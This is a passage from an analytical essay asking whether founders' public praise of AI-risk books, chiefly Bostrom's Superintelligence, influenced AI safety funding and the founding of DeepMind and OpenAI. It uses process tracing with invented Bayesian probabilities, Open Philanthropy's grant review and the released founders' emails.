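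Cook may still have had an effect outside the experiment. His Washington Post article brought the argument to many people, whereas the researchers presented it to the participants in the experiment. A founder who recommends a book on AI could likewise have a large effect by drawing attention to it, but almost none through authority.

Officials seem harder to persuade. Poliquin and Hou (2023), in *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism*, ran two experiments on 514 elected local politicians in the United States. In the first, they told a random group that Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of more than 100 companies, wanted a national register of police misconduct and stricter rules on "no-knock" warrants. Everyone then rated their support for both policies on a five-point scale. Learning of the executives' support changed the average rating by 0.0 points, with a 95 per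 cent confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18, so any real effect was probably small. Poliquin and Hou also report that Chatterji and Toffel found no effect on public opinion when chief executives called for action on climate change.

In the second experiment, politicians imagined that a large business was looking for a site in their region. Some also read that its chief executive had taken positions on social issues that most local people found objectionable. Those politicians were 1.11 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to meet the executive in private, and about as reluctant to support the business in public. Even among politicians with favourable views of big business, willingness to meet privately fell from 4.3 to 3.0. Poliquin and Hou did not test popular opinions, so speaking out might still help executives gain access to officials when the officials and their voters agree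 with them.

The police result may not carry over to AI. An AI founder knows far more about AI than an airline's chief executive knows about policing, and politicians often go to business leaders for expertise when considering legislation. A founder also has much more to gain or lose from a law on AI. If a founder's praise of a book did influence officials, their diaries might show meetings that resulted from it, and they might use the book's arguments in draft laws. A meeting alone would prove little, since the head of a large AI company can usually get one anyway.

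Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama apparently changed political behaviour. Garthwaite and a colleague estimated that it brought him about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. Voting takes little effort, however, while a legislator who backs an unpopular AI law risks losing office.

Experiments that test executives' warnings about AI are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people answered the same survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who thought that reducing the risk should be a global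 priority rose only from 93 to 96 per cent, since nearly everyone already agreed.

People who knew little about the subject beforehand changed most: 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 per cent lowered them. If the same is true elsewhere, praise for a book would sway voters and officials who are new to AI more than it would sway the researchers who advise them. But the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the second survey could not show how long the change would last. A discussion with a critic is also a much stronger influence than a social media post saying "Worth reading".

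### The founder's own later conduct

Praising a book in public could also commit a founder to its ideas. After Altman's 2015 blog post on the danger of AI, journalists and employees could hold him to what he had written, and anyone raising money for AI safety knew he was worth asking. Fundraisers might quote the post in their proposals, or Altman might cite it when explaining an expensive decision. Without evidence like this, it is very hard to separate the effect of the statement from the effect of the belief, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous will probably both say so and act on it.

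### Common causes, business motives and coincidence

All of these traces could appear even if the book and the praise changed nothing. The founder may already have been worried about AI, and that worry could have led to both the praise and the donation. Gates, for example, had spoken publicly about the danger before he recommended *Superintelligence*. What a founder said and funded before he came across a book is therefore important evidence. But a book can still influence a founder who was already worried, by turning a vague worry into a particular project or giving him the name of someone to fund.

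Causation may also run the other way, if the founder praises whatever suits his business. When Musk put "#bitcoin" in his Twitter description, the public did not yet know that Tesla had made a substantial investment in Bitcoin. Cook's opposition to the Indiana law seems to have helped Apple. When Chatterji and Toffel asked another 2,176 people about buying Apple products, those who had read about his opposition were keener to buy than those who had read about his management philosophy or nothing.

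A founder who says that AI could end the world is also saying that his company's product is extraordinarily powerful. If he praises the book to promote his business, we would expect his business interest to predate the praise. We would also expect him to ignore any parts of the book that would cost him money, and to lose interest in it when his business changes direction. Praise that plainly hurts his business is better evidence that he means it.

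In a survey of Americans for *Partisan Animosity and America* (Holliday, 2024), 70.9 per cent thought that corporations take stances as a marketing tactic, and only 33.5 per cent thought that they do so out of sincere belief. This suspicion makes the public harder to persuade, even if it is mistaken.

The third possibility is coincidence, because attitudes to AI were changing anyway. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a few polls that asked the same questions over several years and found growing concern about AI, and surveys in which most of the public wanted regulation. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, three months after Musk praised MacAskill's book, and gave legislators a much more obvious reason to think about AI. If coincidence is the explanation, officials and donors who had never heard of the founder's praise should have acted at about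 the same time and in much the same way as those who had.

### Process tracing

We can't observe what would have happened in 2014 without Musk's post, and there are too few founders for statistics to help much. Historians and social scientists often study such cases with process tracing, which means looking for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

A hoop test sets a condition that an explanation must meet to remain plausible. For example, a book that caused a founder's decision must have reached him, directly or through someone else, before he made it. "Astronomical Waste" fails this test as a cause of SpaceX, because the company came first. Passing a hoop test proves much less than failing one, because founders read many books before they make decisions.

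A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would strongly support an explanation, such as a murder suspect holding a recently fired gun. BetterEvaluation notes that such evidence still does not definitively rule out other explanations. Failing to find it weakens the explanation but does not eliminate it, since a guilty suspect may have discarded the gun. A "straw in the wind" test provides only weak evidence either way. A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the rest, but such evidence is rare.

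No test gives complete certainty, a point made in an essay in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014). The tests differ in how likely the evidence is if the explanation is true and how likely it is if the explanation is false. The table gives made-up probabilities for each kind of test. In every row, the investigator starts with a 25 per cent chance that a book made a difference to a founder's decision.

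| Test | Evidence | Chance of the evidence if the book mattered | Chance if it did not | New chance if the evidence turns up | New chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The founder praises the book in public | 60% | 40% | 33% | 18% |
| Hoop | The founder knew of the book before he decided | 99% | 50% | 40% | Under 1% |
| Smoking gun | A private document from the time credits the book | 40% | 5% | 73% | 17% |
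| Doubly decisive | Full private records show him refusing, reading the book, then agreeing because of it | 95% | 1% | 97% | 2% |

### A worked example with invented numbers

The smoking-gun row is the most useful here. If the starting chance that the book mattered is 25 per cent, then in 2,000 cases like this one it would have mattered in 500 and not in the other 1,500. A private document crediting the book would exist in 40 per cent of the 500 (200 cases) and in 5 per cent of the 1,500 (75 cases). The 5 per cent allows for founders who flatter an author or misjudge their own motives.

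An investigator who finds such a document is in one of those 275 cases. The book mattered in 200 of them, so the chance that it mattered rises from 25 to about 73 per cent. If the investigator searches everything and finds no document, 1,725 cases remain, and the book mattered in 300 of those, so the chance falls to about 17 per cent. Finding the document changes the estimate much more than failing to find it, because people often don't record a book's influence even when it matters.

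The fall to 17 per cent assumes a complete search. If the search covers only half of the relevant documents, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 21 per cent. The messages between Musk and MacAskill from the Twitter lawsuit are an example of a partial search. They were disclosed because of a dispute over buying the company, so there was little reason for them to include Musk's thoughts on moral philosophy.

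The evidence should be a private document written at the time of the decision. A founder who credits a book on stage may want to please the audience, and one who does so ten years later may be making his past decisions seem more coherent than they were. If he tells the same story in ten interviews, an investigator should count it once, because all ten depend on the same memory.

People will disagree about the numbers. A sceptic who starts at 5 per cent instead of 25 would reach only about 30 per cent after finding the document. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017) acknowledges that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, but recommends the exercise partly because it helps people see exactly where they disagree. Two people arguing about whether *Superintelligence* led to a donation might find that they agree about the documents and disagree only about how worried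 the donor already was.

Process tracing also cannot estimate the net effect of a cause, though it can show how and why the cause produced a result, according to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*. Suppose a founder gives $10 million and his emails from that week credit a book. Without the book, he might have given nothing, $8 million, or the same $10 million a year later, and the emails are unlikely to show which.

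## Did Musk's praise of Superintelligence bring money into AI safety research?

Musk promised $10 million for AI safety research on 15 January 2015, five months after he recommended *Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, a small Boston charity run by volunteers, used the money to hold the field's first formal grant competition, and 37 teams shared about $7 million. The book may well have added to Musk's worry about AI, but there is much less evidence that his post about it led to any funding.

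### From the post to the gift

Musk posted his warning after reading *Superintelligence*, according to *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014). The post brought some attention to the few people already working on the problem. *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, reports that news sites covering the post noted how few research centres studied the danger and named CSER and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

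By October Musk was calling on governments to regulate AI. He said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to what was possible, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. On 19 November Zuckerberg invited him to dinner in Palo Alto with two top researchers from Facebook's new AI lab. They tried to convince Musk he was wrong, but he "wasn't budging", Metz (2018) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

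The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It kept journalists out so that people would speak freely, according to the institute's *AI conference* (2015). Musk was among the roughly 80 people who attended, a count given by the Josef Korbel School of International Studies in Denver, where one attendee taught. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, the institute and CSER, paid for the event, according to CSER (2015).

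After the conference, the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that they reliably do what people want. More than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), they included the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk himself. Musk announced his gift on 15 January.

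### Why Musk gave

In the announcement, Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing $10 million. He didn't mention Bostrom or the book. The institute's press release that July was more explicit, saying that the widespread agreement among researchers had "moved" Musk to pay for the programme (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

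This can't be the whole explanation. Musk had been warning about AI for months before the letter, and he had signed it himself. He had also ignored leading AI researchers when he heard them say at Zuckerberg's dinner that there was little to fear, so he seems to have deferred to researchers when they agreed with him.

The letter better explains why Musk gave the money in January and why he gave it to academics. He had just spent a weekend with university scientists who said the problem deserved research, so he had people to fund, and the institute had a list of research topics ready. He and the institute had presumably discussed the $10 million programme at the conference or earlier, since four days is very little time to arrange one that large.

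Musk also had a good reason to credit the researchers in public, whatever had persuaded him. The institute wanted applications from ordinary computer science departments, where a programme inspired by a book on superintelligence might have put people off. News reports that summer, including the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, repeated his January statement about "leading AI researchers", so they add no new evidence.

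Musk read *Superintelligence* well before he gave, so the book could have influenced his donation. There seems to be no private letter or email from the time that credits it, which would have been strong evidence that it did. Musk also had other sources of information about AI. He had met Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in 2012, and was an early investor in the company, as Fortune (2023) noted. He had also invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco company that wanted to build human-level AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk*. These investments don't prove that he was afraid of AI, because he could have made them for profit, but they gave him access to people building advanced AI before he read Bostrom. He had also recommended James Barrat's book on the same danger, so he could have got much the same warning without *Superintelligence*.

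Bostrom could also influence the programme whether or not Musk had read his work. He was on the board of CSER, which helped organise the conference. A member of his Oxford institute also helped organise it and wrote the technical agenda, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Organizer / technical agenda author* (2015). The conference would probably have taken place even if Musk had never heard of the book, since Tallinn was paying for it and the Future of Life Institute had held its opening event in May 2014, before Musk's post.

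It is harder to say whether Musk would have attended. In August 2014 CSER described him only as the founder of Tesla and SpaceX, but by January it was calling him one of its advisers. Perhaps the organisers learned from his post that he was sympathetic and invited him. That would connect the post to the $10 million, but it is a guess based on two short notices on a website.

### Almost 300 applications

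The institute planned to spend $6 million of Musk's money in the first round and keep $4 million for whatever looked most promising later. Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that the institute had chosen 37 of almost 300 proposals. A second round in 2018 gave $2 million to ten researchers, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the first round. This grantmaker, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since late 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff had read the proposals and thought that $6 million would leave too many good ones unfunded. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) also explains that Musk's money had to go out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so if the institute backed a one-year project, it would have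 money left over in the second and third years. Open Philanthropy's grant made room for shorter projects, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

Musk's gift attracted another donor within months, Open Philanthropy, which may not have needed much persuading. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after the gift, but its staff already included a former employee of Bostrom's institute and a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Without Musk, it might well have spent the $1.2 million on AI safety a little later and in some other way. It called the competition the first set of grants aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety, so the gift probably affected who got the money more than whether Open Philanthropy spent it.

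The small grants had a drawback. The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped universities' overhead charges at 15 per cent. Some strong applicants from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why there was so little work on deep learning. In hindsight that was a serious gap, because today's chatbots depend on the technique.

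### Open Philanthropy's review

The best evidence on what the money achieved is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written a year and a half into the projects. By the institute's count, the projects had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, little more than one each, and the researchers had organised or taken part in 87 workshops, though taking part can mean giving a short talk.

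Open Philanthropy also sorted many of the projects by how valuable they looked and whether they had needed the programme.

| Projects | Number | Would they have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgement given |
| Promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
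| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
| The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and its summer programme | 2 | No judgement given, but Open Philanthropy later funded both |

The table covers 29 of the 37 projects if none is counted in two rows. The nine promising projects are the clearest examples of research that Musk's money made possible. One grant, for a research centre, was worth $1.5 million, and the other 36 averaged roughly $153,000. At that average, the nine would have cost about $1.4 million. Adding the four that seemed best for the field's growth would bring the total to about $2 million. So the research that was both promising and unlikely to happen otherwise may have used less than a third of the $7 million.

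These judgements came from people close to the programme. Daniel Dewey, who picked the four best projects, had helped run the competition while working at Bostrom's institute, before Open Philanthropy hired him. He said he had little confidence in his ratings because he had not studied the projects in depth. The Future of Life Institute's staff also read the review before publication. These ties may have biased the review in the programme's favour, which makes its criticisms more believable.

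The most important criticism is that some researchers may have relabelled their existing work. Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that mentioned AI safety but continued research the applicants would have done anyway. An expert in detecting unusual data, for example, could describe an existing project as a way to stop AI systems failing in unfamiliar situations. The project might still be useful for safety, but its papers would be among the 43 even if the grant had changed only their introductions. The review does not report how many projects were like this.

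Open Philanthropy also made modest claims about its own contribution. When it decided to give, about eight projects were below the cut-off. In 2015 it thought these were very unlikely to get money from the competition without its help, but by 2017 it thought the institute could plausibly have funded some of them by trimming other grants. Six of the eight went fairly well, and two made less progress than expected.

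Open Philanthropy's adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, served on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy thought it possible, but wasn't confident, that the experience had also increased Amodei's engagement with AI safety.

### Did government money follow?

The review mentions two possible effects on American government funding, which could have been worth much more than Musk's gift. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic research, called for proposals on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. Russell had argued for including wording similar to that of the institute's competition. Open Philanthropy reported that a programme director at the foundation had contacted him partly because of the open letter, but was not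 sure whether the competition had anything to do with it.

If that account is right, the letter deserves most of the credit. The institute would have published it without Musk's $10 million, since he announced the gift afterwards. His signature may have helped the letter get noticed, but a civil servant seeking advice on computer science had more reason to care about Russell's.

The case for the second effect is weaker. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started a programme on "explainable" AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand. Open Philanthropy suggested that this "may be related" to interest and press coverage around the competition, but had no specific information about a connection. The armed forces also have their own obvious reasons to want to know why a machine picked a target. The review did conclude that academics such as Russell might have more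 influence over these agencies than Open Philanthropy had expected.

### What became of three grantees

Russell won a grant to study how AI systems could learn what people want by watching how they behave. He was already on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board when Musk gave the money, so he didn't need persuading. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which was still working on this kind of problem in 2025 and had between ten and twenty full-time researchers. Many of the 2015 grants were about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. Grants of that size could support early research, but other donors had to pay for most of the centre.

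AI Impacts, a small project that tries to forecast how AI will develop, received $49,310. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this was enough to pay for a part-time researcher for another year, and that the project no longer urgently needed money. Bostrom's institute had given it $8,700 to last until September 2015. AI Impacts later became known for large surveys of AI researchers about when machines will match people, and it still had about three staff in 2025. This looks like the strongest of the three cases for the money making a difference, because a project that depends on one part-time researcher can easily disappear. But the project also belonged to the circle of effective altruists whose work Open Philanthropy thought might have continued anyway.

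The $1.5 million went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. Bostrom said the centre would study the long-term effects of AI and what governments might do as machines overtook people in most areas. Musk was therefore funding research that Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, helped to direct. The Centre for the Governance of AI began at Bostrom's Oxford institute in 2018 and later became independent. Oxford closed the institute in 2024, but the centre had about 40 staff in 2025. The 2015 grant helped to establish AI policy research at Oxford, but the Centre for the Governance of AI began three years later, after several other donors had contributed, so only part of the credit for it belongs to the grant.

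### Did the book change what researchers worked on?

*Superintelligence* may have affected research through Musk's gift and also by persuading scientists directly, including many who had never seen his post. Nobody seems to have asked a representative group of AI researchers whether the book persuaded them.

The closest evidence is a survey from late 2020, which Rose describes in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Open Philanthropy asked 217 people, most of them involved in longtermist work, what had most increased the good they expected to do. Bostrom's writings were among the strongest influences on several measures, as were those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Most of the reported effects probably happened between 2015 and 2018, soon after *Superintelligence* came out.

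Books and other writing still mattered less than people and institutions. When the survey asked people about the few largest influences on their lives, organisations got roughly 40 per cent of the credit given to identifiable sources within the movement, conversations with particular people got 30 per cent, and written work got 15 per cent. Bostrom's share covers all his writings, including "Astronomical Waste".

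Open Philanthropy had invited people whose careers it already thought promising, so the survey largely missed anyone who read Bostrom and was unconvinced. The survey also doesn't show how respondents came across his work, and Musk deserves no credit for the result if a student picked up *Superintelligence* because a friend at university recommended it.

Citations wouldn't settle the question either. A computer scientist can choose a topic for other reasons, then cite *Superintelligence* in the first paragraph of a paper to explain why the topic is important. Another might change careers because of the book and never mention it in their technical papers.

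The number of people working in the field followed a similar pattern, growing fairly slowly from 2010 to 2020 and much faster afterwards. By a rough count, about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, compared with about 400 in 2022. If Musk's gift had transformed the field on its own, the sharp rise should have come sooner, although students who first learned of the subject in 2015 would have needed several years to finish their training.

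The count is especially unreliable for 2015. It estimates each organisation's earlier staff numbers from its recent size, so a centre that grew from three people in 2015 to thirty in 2025 looks too large in 2015. It also leaves out university researchers who work on safety outside dedicated organisations, the people the institute most wanted to reach with Musk's money.

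## Did longtermist writing help bring about DeepMind and OpenAI?

Writing about the danger of superintelligence probably helped both DeepMind and OpenAI get started. DeepMind's founders met an early investor through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for years. Musk and Altman had read Bostrom and shared his fears before they founded OpenAI, but in their emails from the time they repeatedly discussed Google and never mentioned Bostrom.

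### How DeepMind met Peter Thiel

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in early 2014, months before *Superintelligence* came out, so the book and any praise of it came too late to have helped bring about DeepMind. If longtermist writing played a part, it must have been older work, such as Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003 or Yudkowsky's essays.

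When Legg and Hassabis went to America to look for seed money for DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. There he introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Peter Thiel, and Thiel invested. This account comes from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), as described in the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review*.

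*The Optimist*, Hagey's (2025) biography of Altman, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel and describes how Yudkowsky's ideas reached one of DeepMind's founders. Agreement between two books is stronger evidence than one book alone, but both were written more than a decade after the event and may rely on the same people's memories.

Yudkowsky did not have to persuade Legg that AGI was coming. Legg told TIME that more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, he had estimated a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He gave the same estimate in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. Kurzweil's book did help to set Legg on his course, but Kurzweil is a futurist who looks forward to intelligent machines, and his book is not an argument for protecting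 future generations.

Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and a doctorate in neuroscience. When he pitched DeepMind to venture capitalists in 2010, step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to "Use it to solve everything else", as he recalled in an interview reported by McDowell (2026). That pitch did not require any view about extinction.

According to a second *Book review*, posted on LessWrong, Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the "Singularity crowd". But Hassabis shared one of the crowd's assumptions, that AI would be safest as a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world in which a single agent makes the most important decisions. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build superintelligence together. He may have picked this up from Bostrom's readers, although Mallaby connects it with the Manhattan Project and with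 *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a child prodigy and his team save the world.

Thiel doesn't seem to have invested out of fear. He liked DeepMind partly because so few people took AGI seriously in 2010, and by late 2012 he had decided against investing more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind gained access to Thiel through Yudkowsky, whose writing had helped to gather a community. Its conferences were among the few places where a founder could talk to wealthy people about AGI.

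Without the introduction, DeepMind might have found another backer, but it could also have started later or stayed much smaller. Raising money was so difficult that Hassabis later spent half his time on it in California and eventually decided to sell the company.

### Musk loses DeepMind to Google

Musk owned a small stake in DeepMind and bragged about it to Google co-founder Larry Page, which drew Google's attention to the company. In early 2014 Musk tried to buy DeepMind, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Hassabis turned him down, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk was still bitter a year later, according to Mallaby, and called Hassabis an evil genius, citing his past work on a video game called *Evil Genius*.

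*Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014, after Musk had tried to take control of a leading AI company, so the book can't have given him the idea of keeping AI safe by owning it. It could still have made him more worried, or more determined to try again.

Hassabis had bargained with Google for a committee to oversee the safety of DeepMind's work, and he invited Musk to join it, partly to avoid hard feelings. The committee met at SpaceX, where Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans. Both later supported OpenAI, and Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him.

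Musk also fell out with Page, who had been a close friend. He used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk to him about AI late into the night. In the best-known version of their quarrel, Page was at a party with Musk and described a future in which people merged with machines and different kinds of intelligence competed until the best one won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly prefers his own species, and Musk later described the insult as the last straw.

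Accounts differ over when Musk and Page had this argument. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it in 2013, but the New York Times places it at Musk's birthday party in the summer of 2015. If the later date is right, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan for an AI lab, so Page's insult can't have been his reason for agreeing. Musk and Page probably argued about this more than once, though, and Page's general attitude could have influenced Musk well before the party.

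Page was also thinking about the very long run. Some of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the future's value include conscious computer minds, so a longtermist could not dismiss Page's view simply because the minds in it were artificial. A longtermist would want to know whether his machines could feel anything and whether their lives would go well.

### The founding emails

OpenAI and the court released many of the founders' emails in 2024, during a lawsuit between Musk and Altman. The earliest, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, is from 25 May 2015, three months after Altman praised *Superintelligence* on his blog. In it, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

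Sam Altman asked Elon Musk whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought they could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, give the technology to the world through a nonprofit, and offer the people working on it start-up-like pay if the project succeeded. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

In this email, Altman wondered about stopping AI, which he would hardly have done unless he feared it. He also wanted to beat Google, and he thought he could assemble most of the best people in the field. But even if AI was dangerous, it didn't follow that he should build it. He could have paid for safety research, as Musk had done that January, or campaigned for regulation.

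Altman was preparing a public letter about regulation. In an email on 24 June, he suggested waiting to release it until the lab was under way. He could then say that, since they were now building AI themselves, he had been thinking about what limits the world needed.

In the same email, Altman proposed that the lab create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the version of the future that "seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology, and five governors would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

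Altman proposed five governors: Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz, Musk and himself. Three of the five had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* within the previous eleven months, and Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority that March. Altman may have picked them because they took the danger seriously, but they were also all rich and well connected, so the list is only weak evidence that he did.

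By 20 November the plan was for a nonprofit board made up of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher. The lab would need the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator. Two days later he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that the $100 million they planned to announce would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He said they should announce $1 billion, and that he would "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide".

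Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening on 8 December. In his draft, Musk promised to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, free from any duty to make money, and to spread the technology widely so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". Altman kept both points in his version. Neither opening mentions extinction or machines escaping human control. But Musk had told Altman that the announcement was meant to attract talented researchers, and a warning about the end of the world might have put some of them off.

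OpenAI launched on 11 December. That morning Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on OpenAI's team, and he asked Musk whether he could raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk told the new staff that rivals outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin" but that they had right on their side.

Musk's worry about DeepMind soon grew. In February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This seems to be a hostile description of the singleton idea. Musk and Hassabis both thought AGI could be extremely dangerous, but they disagreed about whether one careful team should build it, as Hassabis concluded. Musk didn't want any single team to control it, especially DeepMind.

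None of the released emails mentions Bostrom, *Superintelligence* or future generations. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born", and in January 2018 Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Both remarks would fit in Bostrom's book, but they were written more than a year after OpenAI was founded. OpenAI or the court chose which emails to release, some passages are blacked out, and the founders also met and spoke on the phone.

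### Scott Alexander's objection

On 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI launched, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?". He argued that OpenAI's plan to share its technology could make the danger from AI worse.

The objection depends on the possibility of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that nobody has time to fix a mistake or catch up. If safe AI also takes longer to build than unsafe AI, a careful lab needs a lead over careless ones. Suppose it is two years ahead and needs one extra year for safety work. It can finish that work with a year to spare if it keeps its research secret. But if it publishes everything, a careless lab can copy the design, skip the safety work and turn on its own system a year before the careful lab is ready.

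On 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent sent Musk the essay, adding that open research was no "panacea" and might increase the risk. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within an hour. He agreed that in a hard takeoff, openness would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe AI. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to succeeding. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was good for recruitment for the moment, and Musk replied "Yup" to his email.

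Sutskever's answer works only if OpenAI can tell when it is getting close, and if its earlier publications haven't already given careless rivals most of what they need. Still, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, he evidently took seriously an argument from the same circle of writers as Yudkowsky and Bostrom. But he was responding to an essay that somebody had just sent, so we can't tell from his email whether he had thought about hard takeoffs before he joined.

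### What Musk told the court

Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024 over the lab's turn from a charity into a business. At the 2026 trial, he testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. He had made a similar claim before the lawsuit, telling Tucker Carlson in 2023 that OpenAI existed because Page wasn't taking AI safety seriously enough.

There are some reasons to believe him. He was under oath, OpenAI's lawyers could challenge him, and the emails confirm that he was preoccupied with Google. But his earlier interview adds no independent support.

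Memory is a poor guide to motives after eleven years, and Musk seems to have misremembered even how much he gave OpenAI, which is much easier to check. In 2023 he posted that he had donated about $100 million, but Fortune (2023) noted that others soon doubted this. The figure at trial was about $38 million, less than 4 per cent of the $1 billion he had wanted to announce.

The story about Page also suited Musk's legal case. He wanted the court to see OpenAI as a gift to humanity that its other founders had taken for themselves. A quarrel in which he defended humanity fits that account much better than resentment over a company he had failed to buy. Altman's side had the opposite incentive, to make Musk look as if he wanted control, so their testimony about his motives deserves the same suspicion.

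The trial ended with a verdict in May 2026. The court could rule on the legal claims without deciding which of Musk's motives came first or whether a book had influenced him.

### Fear, rivalry and ambition

A motive can help explain OpenAI's founding only if it existed before Altman's email of May 2015. A private document from the time that states the motive would be strong evidence for that explanation.

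| Explanation | Did the motive exist in time? | Does a private document support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear learned from *Superintelligence* | Yes. Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and Altman did in February 2015 | The emails show fear, but none credits the book |
| Rivalry with Google | Yes. Musk lost DeepMind to Google in early 2014 | Yes. Altman's first email gives it as a reason, and Musk's emails of 2016 dwell on it |
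| Ambition | Probably. Altman later said that he wanted to start an AGI project in 2014 | Partly. The founders planned to build the first AGI, and two of them later questioned the others' motives |

Rivalry with Google is the best-documented explanation for why Musk co-founded OpenAI, but it can't be the whole explanation. Google also led in online search and maps, and Musk did not start a nonprofit to stop it there. He must have believed that AGI would be far more powerful than ordinary software, and dangerous in the wrong hands. *Superintelligence* argues for this, but Musk could have got the idea elsewhere, for example from Hassabis or from Barrat's *Our Final Invention*.

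*Superintelligence* is more likely to have influenced Altman, whose February 2015 blog post followed its reasoning closely. But in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he recalled that people were scared to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to build AGI. He didn't say which month this began, but if it was before July, his plans predate the book's publication. His recollection also makes him look far-sighted, which is convenient for the head of an AI company.

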